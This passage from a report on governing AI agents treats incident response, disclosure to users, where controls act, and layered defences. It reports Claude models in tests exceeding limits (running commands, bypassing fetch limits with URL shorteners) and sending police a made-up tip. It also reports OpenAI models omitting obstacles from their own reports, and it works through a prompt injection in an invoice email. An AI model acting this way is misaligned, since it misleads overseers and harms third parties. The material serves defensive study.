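- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
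- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using URL shorteners to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a made-up tip through a form for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about a killing. It claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

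A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. The police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

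Isolation would have been the best control. The model could have practised on saved copies of web pages, where submitting a form would not affect the real site. If the test needed live pages, software outside the model could have blocked form submissions. This would be a weaker control because some websites also change data when a visitor opens a link. The filter would also have to check where each link finally leads, as well as the address the model requests, because the URL shorteners hide the destination.

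Anthropic couldn't have recalled the tip even if it had detected the problem sooner, but it could have warned the police the same day, before a detective spent time on it. Its classifier for escapes and unexpected internet access would probably have missed this case, because the task involved visiting real websites. A simpler monitor that flagged every submitted form would have been more likely to catch it.

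Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It plans to keep access suspended until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In effect, Anthropic made a whole activity fail closed. It can't run tests that need the live web in the meantime, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff while it doesn't know what its monitoring misses.

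### Learning from an incident

The security agencies advise organisations to write procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, and to test them regularly. A shop could rehearse by pretending that its refund agent is paying strangers. Staff would find out whether anyone on duty can block the payment tool and whether they know whom to call at the payment company.

The agencies recommend investigating real incidents with a method called Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST). Investigators look at how software, people and rules interacted, instead of stopping at the first component that failed. In the Philadelphia case, where the model invented a tip, they would learn more by also asking why the test used live pages, why the instructions didn't mention forms and why nobody noticed for so long.

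Investigators should also look for similar cases, and they can easily search too narrowly. After the security tests in which Claude reached real systems, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) and found three incidents. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but had been missed in the first search.

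Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Using a model makes a search of this size possible, but a Claude model may share blind spots with the Claude models it is checking, so people should also review a random sample.

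The shop can do this on a much smaller scale. If it finds one double refund, it should search the payment company's records for others, because few customers report being refunded twice. It can then add the case to the tests that every new version of the agent has to pass.

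## What must users and the public be told about an agent?

A customer whose refund never arrives can report it only if she knows whom to contact. Staff who work with the agent need to know more, such as how it tends to fail. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that one record rarely serves everyone. A full log may expose private data, and a short summary may leave out what someone needs to dispute an action. The table applies their advice and IMDA's to the shop.

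| Audience | What they need to know | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who gives the task, here the customer | That this is an AI agent; what it can do; what data it uses; what it did; whom to contact | Before the first request, and after each action | A notice in the chat; a confirmation with a reference number |
| The employee who works with the agent | What it may do; how it fails; how to stop or overrule it | Before starting, with refreshers | Training; a usage policy; the screen that shows each case |
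| A third party, such as a website or another customer | That an agent acted, and for whom; what it changed; how to get that corrected | At first contact, or once the action affects them | An identifier the website can check; a message with a reference number |
| The public and regulators | Test results, safeguards and serious incidents | Before release, and after major changes or incidents | Published safety documents; incident reports; records on request |

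### What the user should know at the start

IMDA says users should know, at a minimum, what actions the agent can take, what access it has to their data and what they are responsible for. It wants organisations to state in the interface that the user is dealing with an agent, since few people read separate documentation. Organisations should also give users a human to contact if the agent malfunctions or makes a decision they dislike and, where necessary, get their explicit consent to use their data.

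The shop could use the notice to tell customers that the refund agent can look up orders and pay some refunds but can't change bank details, and that they can ask for a person at any point. The shop doesn't need to publish the £100 limit, because customers can use the agent without knowing it, and publishing it would help people keep false claims just below it.

Workday, a maker of finance and human resources software, gives users factsheets that also list what its agents can't do. Its recruiting agent can compare candidates with a job's requirements, but it can't make hiring decisions or change workers' records. These limits are more useful than a general promise that people stay in control, because a tester can check them, for example by trying to make the agent change a record. The agent also explains each recommendation, including the data it considered and any uncertainties, although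 such explanations aren't always complete. IMDA's case study describes the information given to the people who use the agent, but not what candidates are told about their screening.

### The EU's notice requirement

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says this duty covers AI agents. According to AKOS, the duty applies only when the software is an AI system, the provider intends it to interact with people, the communication is direct, and the system is actually interacting with a person. A menu of fixed replies doesn't qualify because it isn't AI.

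The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes an exception where the use of AI is obvious. Another law firm, William Fry, calls this exception narrow. A shop whose agent signs its emails "Emma" shouldn't rely on it, because customers could take the agent for a person.

Article 50(1) requires much less than IMDA recommends. One line saying "You are chatting with an AI" could satisfy it without mentioning that the agent can make payments. Companies may also disagree about who has to write that line. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that platforms for building business agents generally leave disclosure to their business customers. But Article 50(1) puts the duty on the provider, which could build in a notice that those customers can't remove.

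### The agent's report of its own work

After a task, the user mostly depends on the agent's own account of what it did. That account is a transparency control, and it can mislead even if every sentence is true. Suppose staff ask the refund agent to clear 40 requests, and it can't find the order records for three of them. It pays the other 37 and reports that it has "worked through the queue". Because the report doesn't mention the three unpaid requests, staff close the queue and those customers are left waiting.

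In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores mean developers are falling behind, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

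The result from Codex suggests that a deployer should ask explicitly for failures. The shop could tell its agent to list every request it didn't complete, the reason, and any departure from the usual procedure. Since the model may not comply, ordinary software should also compare the 40 requests with the 37 payment confirmations and show staff the difference. The count wouldn't reveal every obstacle. For example, the number of payments might look normal even if the agent couldn't open the current refund policy and used last year's.

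Shi and DiFranzo warn that a short summary of an agent's actions can hide the one step that mattered, and that the same system may act, explain what it did and vouch for the result. A user can check the summary against a list of the agent's actions, if there is one. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of 30 agents showed a detailed list along with their reasoning, while six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool calls.

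### Training employees and keeping their skills

Employees who use agents at work need the same information as customers, plus training. IMDA recommends teaching them when not to use an agent (with confidential data, for example), how to write instructions, and how to recognise common failures, such as invented facts or an agent stuck in a loop after an error. It also suggests refresher training and an easy way for employees to report actions they had to override, so that developers can fix the cause.

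Training also has to preserve skills that the agent makes less necessary. New staff often learn a job by doing its simplest tasks, which are usually the first an agent takes over. IMDA advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give people enough practice to keep them. The shop could have new staff decide a few refunds by hand each week.

Ant International, a payments company, is trying out a way to inform employees before an agent starts. An employee describes a goal in plain language, such as finding suspicious outgoing connections that might indicate an attack. Software drafts a step-by-step procedure, which the employee can read and change. Compliance officers can read it too. The software turns the procedure into code only after the employee confirms it. The code might still differ from the text the employee approved, so the system adds checks, such as reconstructing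 the original task from the output, and tells the user when the agent has to retry. The case study doesn't report how often these checks catch a mistake.

### How can a website recognise an agent?

An agent also deals with organisations that didn't choose to use it. If a customer sends her own agent to a shop's website, the shop may want to know whether the visitor is software and which company runs it. The shop can use several signs to find out.

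| Identifier | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-Agent string | The visiting program sends a short label with each request | Any program can copy another's label |
| Published internet addresses | The website checks whether the request came from the agent company's servers | Doesn't work if the agent runs on the user's own computer |
| Signed request | The company signs each request with a secret key, and the website verifies the signature with a matching public key | Doesn't show who the user is or what she authorised |

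At the end of 2025, seven of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had published stable labels (user-agent strings) and IP address ranges. Six of the 30 used labels like the Chrome browser's and home or local IP addresses, which made them look like ordinary visitors. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests.

Some companies dispute whether agents should have to follow websites' rules for automated visitors. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to tell these visitors which pages to avoid. Perplexity, an AI search company, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant and so needn't follow the file. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself.

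Perplexity's argument has some merit, because a shop that can recognise agents can also block them to stop customers comparing prices. The argument is strongest for an agent that only reads public pages. When an agent buys, books or cancels something, the website may have to investigate or reverse the action, which is harder if it can't tell that an agent was involved.

Identifying the agent to the website doesn't inform the other people its actions affect. The gym customer who lost a waiting-list place to someone else's AI assistant never interacted with it, so a notice like the EU's wouldn't have reached them. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each consequential action a reference number, which an affected person could use to find out what happened to them, whose authority the agent claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to get the action corrected. They wouldn't need to see the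 user's private conversation with the agent.

### What do developers publish about safety?

The public and regulators need to know about the agent as a product as well as its individual actions. The AI Agent Index is the most detailed survey of what developers publish. Staufer and colleagues narrowed 95 candidates to 30 prominent general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025: 12 chat products with tools, five browser agents and 13 platforms for business tasks. They recorded 45 items about each from public documents and correspondence with developers, but did not test the agents.

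Eight of the items concerned safety, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56%. Information was missing for 66% of the entries for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight items.

Only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a developer's report on tests and risks) about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model covers only part of the agent. Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents, and documented outside testing for only three. Developers published scores on capability tests for nine.

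A developer with an empty entry may still have tested its agent privately or given the results only to customers. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The survey is almost a year old and leaves out agents built for a single field. Even so, a shop choosing among these products at the time could often have learned what an agent could do but not how safely it did it. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is probably not enough.

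### Can people challenge what an agent did?

Shi and DiFranzo examined whether public documents explain how to stop, check, repair or challenge an agent's action, a question the Index doesn't focus on. They are concerned about a problem they call the reduced-supervision paradox, in which an agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but holding anyone to account then depends more on the permissions, records and checks around the agent.

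They examined 63 public documents on agents and their governance. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One researcher recorded whether each document described each function clearly, partly, unclearly or not at all. The table leaves out the few cases where a function didn't apply.

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
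|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent reaches its tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or records of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery from a harmful effect | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Contestability means that a person can challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy. A document passed this test only if it described how a person could do this. A feedback form with no documented review counted as partial or unclear. Only one document passed, and it was about designing AI systems that people can challenge, not about a working agent.

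The sample explains some of this large imbalance. None of the 46 research papers passed, which is unsurprising because a laboratory agent has no customers who might appeal. Among the other 17 documents, 11 clearly described the agent's tools, but only one described a way to challenge its actions. The imbalance remains in this group, though 17 documents is a very small sample and no second researcher checked the coding. Shi and DiFranzo limit their claim to what the public can see, since companies may have complaint procedures that these documents don't mention.

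To pass the test, the shop could put a reference number in every refund email and refusal, with a link for contacting a person who can see the agent's records and change the decision. Sending the complaint back to the agent that made the decision would not be an adequate review. The link should also work for someone who never used the agent, such as a customer whose order the agent refunded by mistake. The shop would have to keep the records long enough for people to notice an error, and tell them when to expect an answer.

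### Does disclosure shift the burden to users?

A notice can protect the company more than the customer. IMDA suggests, for instance, that a user's responsibilities could include double-checking everything the agent tells them. A customer can check her order number but can't easily tell whether the agent applied the shop's policy correctly, and if she has to check everything, the agent saves her little time. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the correct fare rules were elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have checked one part of the site against another.

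Shi and DiFranzo make a broader version of this objection. When a company only shows users what its agent did, users have to find and prove mistakes themselves, often after it is too late to change anything. More detailed logs can make this worse if the company treats publishing them as a substitute for fixing errors.

Information about an agent arguably becomes useful when people can also refuse, pause or appeal. A customer who learns that she is dealing with an agent benefits if she can ask for a person instead. An employee who sees that an agent is about to make a wrong payment needs a way to stop it. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but none for four agents that could run on their own. Shi and DiFranzo want documentation to state which actions cannot be undone, and they want stronger checks before those actions.

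These powers can be weak in practice. If the shop accepts refund requests only through its agent, a customer who refuses to use the agent gives up her refund. A stop button wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database. Many people won't appeal over £45, so the shop should correct the errors it finds without waiting for complaints.

The objection is much weaker against disclosure to business buyers and regulators, because they can act on what they learn. A customer can do very little after learning that a model sometimes leaves failed tasks out of its reports, but a shop can refuse to buy an agent until the supplier has tested it for that fault, and a regulator can ask the shop why it bought the agent without that test.

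## Which control acts where between a user's request and the agent's action?

The shop can write its £100 refund limit into the agent's instructions, build it into the software that handles payments, or ask the payment company to enforce it. A customer's message might lead the agent to ignore a written instruction, but it can't change the payment software. A deployer therefore needs to know which controls it has and where each one acts on the five-layer stack.

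The table gives one example for each layer and category, using the refund agent. The arrangement is this report's own, and several controls would also fit in a neighbouring cell. "Weak" marks a cell where the control depends mainly on the model's cooperation or on another organisation.

| Layer | Governance | Validation | Audit | Resilience | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | Customers can claim only on their own orders | Planted errors that test whether approvers notice | Record of who asked and who approved | Stop button for staff | Notice that the customer is dealing with an AI agent |
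| Instructions, data and memory | A named owner approves changes to the instructions | Test messages with hidden instructions | Stored copies of the message and the policy version | Earlier instructions and memory, ready to restore | Statement of what data the agent can reach |
| Model and planning | Weak: a written rule in the prompt | The same cases run many times | Weak: the agent's written reasoning | Weak: an earlier model version, if the supplier still offers it | Weak: the agent's own explanation |
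| Tools and protocols | Software holds payments above £100 for approval | An attempted payment of £101 | Record of each call and the rule that allowed it | Block on the payment tool | List of what the agent can and can't do |
| Actions in outside systems | Weak: contract terms with the payment company | Weak: the payment company's test accounts | Comparison with the payment company's records | Recovery of wrong payments | Confirmation with a reference number and a contact |

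### Why the planning layer is hard to control

Four of the six weak cells are in the model and planning layer. Software can check a tool call against a rule because the call has named fields, such as an amount that can be compared with a limit. A plan is harder to check because it is usually free text, and an agent can describe the same action in different ways. For example, an agent that intends to make two payments of £70 might write that it is splitting the refund to stay under the limit, or that two payments will be more convenient for the customer.

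IMDA's sample controls for tools include strict input formats and least privilege. For planning, IMDA suggests prompting the agent to check its plan against the user's instructions, summarise the task and ask for clarification, and logging the plan for the user to review. These planning controls depend on the model following the prompts and on someone reading the log.

Koch cites research showing that models that are safe in text aren't reliably safe in their tool calls. He also cites a system that checks each step before the tool runs. When agents were under attack, the system reduced their harmful tool calls by 65% on average, which still left about a third of them. The agents also completed about 10% more of their harmless tasks.

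The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest stronger measures for planning. Designers can define the agent's workflow explicitly, monitoring software can compare the agent's current objectives with an approved version, and a second agent can check new tasks against policy. A fixed workflow is probably the most dependable because it takes some decisions away from the model. For example, the shop's software could block the payment tool until the agent has looked up the order. But a fixed workflow can't adapt to cases its designers didn't foresee, and adapting to them is a large part of the reason for using an agent.

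A bad plan does no harm until the agent acts on it, so checks on tool calls can make up for much of the weakness in planning, but not for poor judgement within the agent's permissions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges this limit of its design, which stops agents exceeding their authority but doesn't improve their decisions. If the refund agent wrongly rejected every claim for a cracked kettle, it would break no payment rule, and the shop would have to find the fault through testing, audits or complaints.

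In the bottom row, by contrast, two cells are weak because another organisation runs the system. The shop can't write the payment company's rules or experiment freely on live accounts. A deployer that buys its agent may have the same problem higher up the stack. The five-plane design intercepts an agent at seven points, but only if the agent's software allows it. If the software exposes only one of those points, the deployer gets a fraction of the protection.

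### How other maps divide the controls

Hsu and colleagues list 55 controls for agents in financial firms and sort them into six layers.

| Their layer | Controls | Example | Nearest place on the five-layer stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | The model flags irreversible actions | Model and planning |
| Tool | 10 | Caps on the value, number and speed of payments | Tools and protocols |
| Harness | 11 | Approval gates; a tested kill switch | Several layers |
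| Environment | 9 | Limits on network connections; rollback of changes | Tools and protocols; outside systems |
| Inter-agent | 8 | Rules on which agents may delegate tasks | Links between agents |
| Control plane | 8 | Evaluation before anyone can publish a new agent | All layers, for every agent on a platform |

The inter-agent controls apply only to systems with several agents, and the control-plane controls apply only to platforms where staff build many agents. That leaves 39 controls for an agent like the shop's.

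The number of controls in a layer is a poor measure of its strength. The model layer has nearly as many as the tool layer, but most of them rely on the model to do something, such as state its uncertainty or refuse work outside its scope. The tool layer includes leaving out a dangerous capability altogether, so the agent can't use it whatever messages it receives.

The catalogue has no separate layer for the user or for the material an agent reads. It also contains little on informing the public, because Hsu and colleagues focus on operational reliability and leave fairness, explainability and consumer protection to other frameworks.

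Hsu and colleagues don't tell firms which of the 55 to adopt. They contrast this with a more prescriptive model, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore published with industry partners in July 2026. Under that model, software checks an agent's identity, its delegated authority, the institution's controls and risk thresholds before the agent acts.

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) instead divide the problem by scale into four levels, which are single agents, groups of agents, teams of people and agents, and whole fleets. They report that 82% of documented agent failures in production involved more than one level. The figure comes from their own coding of public reports, and their levels aren't the layers of the stack, so it doesn't show how often a fault spreads from, say, data to tools. It is still a good reason to test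 controls together as well as one at a time.

### Where the law reaches

The planning layer is also the one the law covers least, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026), which scores six regimes against eight layers. Four of the regimes are legal (the EU AI Act, India's data protection law, China's AI rules, and US federal and state law), and two are voluntary (NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001).

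A regime scores 0 for a layer if none of its provisions reach it, 1 if it reaches the layer only indirectly or through voluntary guidance, 2 if a general duty covers the layer, and 3 if a specific, enforceable duty targets it. The EU AI Act, for instance, scores 3 for source data because it has specific duties on data. It scores 1 for action because it reaches that layer only through general duties on deployers and a requirement that people can stop the system.

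The averages below come from the published scores for the six regimes.

| Group | Layer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Source data | 2.3 |
| | Retrieval of documents | 1.2 |
| | Model | 2.3 |
| | Output | 1.7 |
| Agentic | Memory | 1.0 |
| | Agent (reasoning and delegation) | 0.3 |
| | Action | 0.8 |
| | Feedback (monitoring and new data) | 1.7 |

The four classical layers score 1.9 on average, compared with 1.0 for the four agentic layers. Four of the six regimes score zero on the agent layer. In the researchers' reading, no regime defines how one agent may delegate authority to another or requires separate authorisation for each action.

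Darapaneni and colleagues make clear that these scores are judgements about legal texts, and they publish the basis for each one so that readers can change a score and recalculate. There is a good case for changing some of them. The stated scale caps voluntary guidance at 1, but NIST's voluntary framework gets 3 for both model and output, and ISO/IEC 42001 gets 2 for three of its layers. Applying the cap to both lowers the averages to about 1.5 and 0.9, which shrinks the gap between them by roughly a quarter.

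Averaging also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which a ranking doesn't justify. The division between classical and agentic layers isn't entirely clean either, because the feedback layer scores as high as the output layer.

The low scores suggest that general AI rules give deployers little help in deciding what to check just before an agent acts. Other laws may still constrain the agent's actions, because the matrix leaves out most rules for particular industries. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that financial law often regulates a decision whoever or whatever makes it.

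### Koch's method for placing a requirement

Koch proposes a way to make that decision, starting from a standard or a company policy. It has five steps:

1. State the aim, such as keeping large purchases under human control.
2. Rewrite it as a control with seven items, including the action, the condition to check and the accountable owner.
3. Judge how well software could enforce it while the agent runs.
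4. Assign it to one or more of four layers: governance objectives, design, run time and assurance.
5. Name the evidence to keep and the person who owns the control.

Koch's four layers mostly describe when a control acts, while the five-layer stack describes where it acts. For a single payment tool, removing the tool would be a design control, holding a payment would be a run-time control, and auditing a month of payments would be assurance.

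The third step matters most. Koch reserves run-time enforcement for requirements that are observable, determinate and time-sensitive. A requirement is observable if software can obtain the relevant facts before the action, determinate if the rule gives a clear answer without much judgement, and time-sensitive if a later review would come too late to prevent the harm. The interruption caused by the control also has to be tolerable, since people tend to bypass a control that makes the system unusable.

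Koch applies the method to an agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. The agent's requirements include getting human approval for purchases above €5,000 (a threshold he chose for illustration) and ranking suppliers fairly.

| Test | "Purchases above €5,000 need approval" | "Treat suppliers fairly" |
|---|---|---|
| Observable before the action? | Yes. The order contains the amount. | Rarely. Unfairness often appears only across many orders. |
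| Determinate? | Yes. Software compares two numbers. | No. People can disagree about how to weigh price, speed and past service. |
| Time-sensitive? | Yes. The company may not be able to cancel the purchase. | Usually not. The company can review the ranking and correct it. |

Suppose the agent gives 70 of its first 100 orders to one supplier. It may be favouring that supplier unfairly, or the supplier may offer the best prices. Checking the next order won't show which is true, but an auditor could compare the quotes, look at why other suppliers lost and ask those suppliers whether they had the same information.

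The company could replace the aim with a rule that no supplier may receive more than 40% of orders. Software can easily enforce that rule, but it would sometimes force the company to pay more for a worse product, and it would permit any amount of favouritism below 40%. Koch warns against narrowing a broad aim into a misleading rule like this. The company would do better to enforce the clear parts of fairness, such as giving every supplier the same deadline for quotes, and leave the rest to audits and people.

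The other three requirements in Koch's example are easier to place. A rule that only approved vendors may receive orders scores high because software can look up the vendor before each order. Restricting the agent to the systems it needs scores high to medium and relies on both narrow credentials and run-time checks. Making every change traceable and repeatable scores medium to high because software must create the records during the run, but investigators use them afterwards.

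The method is less clear when the tests give different answers. The rule "Never send a supplier confidential information" is urgent because the company can't recall an email, but deciding what is confidential may take judgement. Koch doesn't say how to weigh the tests in such cases. His default is to send ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person, which works only if that person receives few enough to consider each one properly.

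Koch also finds that run-time checks work best when designers have already restricted what the agent can do. A list of approved vendors is much easier to enforce if the agent has only procurement tools and limited credentials. An agent with broad access might have several other ways to send money.

### An £8,000 invoice with a planted instruction

Suppose an employee asks a procurement agent to pay an £8,000 invoice for office furniture. The supplier is on the approved list and the invoice is genuine. But an attacker has got into the supplier's email account and added a line to the message that came with the invoice, instructing the agent to replace the supplier's bank details with a new account number before paying. The company requires a person's approval for any payment above £5,000.

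| Layer | What the company checks | What it records | What a miss would allow | What could still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | Whether the employee may request this payment | Her identity, the request and the time | Someone without authority could start a payment | Approval of payments above £5,000 |
| Instructions, data and memory | Whether the email contains instructions or new bank details | A copy of the email and the supplier record in force | The planted line reaches the model, and perhaps its memory | A comparison of the plan with the employee's request |
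| Model and planning | Whether paying the invoice requires each step in the plan | The plan and the model version | The agent tries to change the bank details and pay | Limits on the agent's tools |
| Tools and protocols | Whether the agent may edit bank details; whether the account is verified; whether a person has approved | Each call, including blocked ones, with the rule and the approver | The payment instruction goes to the bank with the attacker's account number | The bank's checks on the receiving account |
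| Actions in outside systems | Whether the account holder's name matches the supplier | The bank's reference and the receiving account | The attacker receives £8,000 | Reconciliation or a complaint from the supplier, then an attempt to recover the money |

The first check should let the request through, because the employee is entitled to make it. The attack enters with the email, so better identity checks on staff wouldn't help. Checking the sender's address wouldn't reveal the attack either, because the message really does come from the supplier's account.

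A filter might detect that the planted line is an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such filters but expect input controls only to "partially mitigate" common risks. The attacker can avoid obvious commands by writing what looks like an ordinary business notice: "Our bank details have changed. Please use the account below."

Separating reading from acting gives more protection. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a design by the programmer Simon Willison in which one model reads untrusted documents but has no tools. It passes a structured summary to a second model, which has the tools but never receives the original text. For the invoice, the summary might contain only an invoice number, an amount and an account number. This would remove the attacker's command, but the account number could still be false, so the company still has to verify the account.

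At the planning layer, a reviewer could notice that the employee asked for a payment and didn't mention new bank details. But suppliers sometimes change banks, so an agent or a second model might reasonably treat updating the record as part of the job. The reviewer would have to know that the company never accepts new details by email alone.

The tools layer offers the firmest protection if the company sets it up carefully. The company should check each payment against a verified record of the supplier's bank details, which the agent can read but not edit. If the agent could edit the record, it could replace the account number and then make the payment, and the check would still pass.

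The £5,000 approval rule is less useful here than it looks, because the approver sees a genuine £8,000 invoice from a known supplier and has good reason to approve it. The screen needs to show that the receiving account is new and that nobody has verified it. The approver can then phone the supplier, using a number from the original contract and not from the email. Nobody would have reviewed the request if the invoice had been for £4,800, so the company should require approval for any payment to a new account, whatever the amount.

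If every check fails and the bank sends the money, the company still owes the supplier £8,000. It may discover the fraud when it compares its payments with the supplier's statement, or when the supplier asks about the missing payment. The records would then show that the employee made an ordinary request, the new account number came from the email, and a particular rule let the payment through. Staff would know to search for other payments to the same account and remove the false details from the agent's memory.

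Checks on payments aren't enough to stop a variation of this attack. The attacker could leave the bank details alone and add a false delivery note, so that the company pays for furniture it never received. The supplier, amount and account would all pass the checks. To catch the fraud, someone would have to compare the note with the warehouse's own delivery records. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that controls on what an agent reads, plans and does complement one another, and that guardrails on actions can't fully neutralise false information that entered earlier.

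### How much does a second check add?

Several checks give the company several chances to stop a fraud, but the total protection depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss an attack is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. Of 10,000 attacks, about ten would succeed. If all three checks miss exactly the same attacks, the combined miss rate stays at 10% and 1,000 attacks succeed, just as they would with a single check.

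Safety engineers often picture layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows that if ten layers each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all of them fail together is one in ten billion, but only if the failures are independent.

Measurements suggest that they often aren't. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against attempts to make a language model break its rules. The researchers could measure fifteen pairs of defences, and in every pair the failures tended to occur together. The correlation $\varphi$ ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that both always fail on the same attacks. If two checks each miss a share $p$ of attacks, the share that both miss is

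$$p^2 + \varphi\,p(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 10%, two independent checks would together miss 1% of attacks. At the correlations in that test, two checks would miss between 3.7% and about 7.8%. The second check would still help, but much less than if the two were independent. The test covered single messages to one model, so the correlations for a procurement agent could be quite different.

Almost all of the association between the defences' failures disappeared once the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty. This suggests that the defences failed together largely because some attacks were hard for all of them to stop. The finding gives deployers little reassurance, because a determined attacker will look for those attacks.

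Software engineers encountered the same problem long before AI agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers working separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the difficult parts. AI-written programs also tend to fail together. In a study by Nogueira and colleagues of 224 problems and twelve models, a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

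A second language model may be a weak check on the first. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers make correlated errors and that models acting as judges prefer their own outputs. The paper describes it as a key unanswered question whether an agent's layers of protection fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

A check also has to examine the part of the system where the attack is. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with invented detection rates for instructions hidden in retrieved documents:

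| Protection in place | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| The model's own resistance | 80% |
| Plus a filter on the user's request | 76% |
| Plus a filter on the output | 42% |
| Plus a separate model for reading untrusted documents | 4.2% |

The filter on the user's request adds almost no protection because the attack isn't in the request. In the same model, the two filters together also wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

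In the invoice case, a filter that reads the email and a model that reviews the plan might both accept a convincing notice about new bank details. A check that compares the account number with a verified record doesn't use the email's wording, so clever wording can't defeat it. It can fail in other ways, for instance if the record is out of date. Fixed rules can also have high miss rates. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* cites a rule-based layer that missed 52.9% of the cases in one outside test set.

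Checks that work differently can still share a weakness if they rely on the same data. Suppose the payment software and the approver's screen both take the supplier's bank details from one database. An attacker who changes the details there defeats the automatic check and misleads the approver. A phone call to the supplier doesn't depend on the database, as long as the approver gets the number from somewhere else.

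The company can measure how often its checks miss the same attacks. With real payments disabled, it could run the same 300 simulated attacks against each of three checks separately and record which ones each check misses. If each check misses 10% independently, the expected number missed by all three is 0.3, but if they all miss the same 10%, it is 30. A test of this size can't confirm a combined miss rate as low as 0.1%, but it would easily reveal a large overlap. If the overlap is large, replacing one of the checks with a telephone call would probably help more than adding a fourth check that reads the same email.

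## What changes when several agents or suppliers are involved?

Suppose the shop has a refund agent that can pay back up to £100, and adds a goodwill agent that can give unhappy customers up to £50 in store credit. A customer with a faulty £90 kettle writes to both and receives £90 in cash and £50 in credit. Neither agent exceeded its limit, and testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong. The shop needed a limit on the combined refund and credit for each order, which neither agent's own controls could enforce.

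Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They discuss organisations that control all their own agents, so the problem exists even without outside suppliers.

### Three ways to arrange agents

Using several agents lets deployers specialise each one, run them in parallel, and give each narrower permissions than a single agent that does everything. IMDA describes three simple ways to arrange them.

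| Arrangement | How it works | In the shop | How an error can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each agent's output is the next agent's input | One agent reads the complaint, the next checks the policy, and the last pays | A misread date passes down the line |
| Supervisor | One agent gives tasks to specialist agents | A supervising agent asks for the order details, then calls the payment agent | A mistaken supervisor misdirects every specialist |
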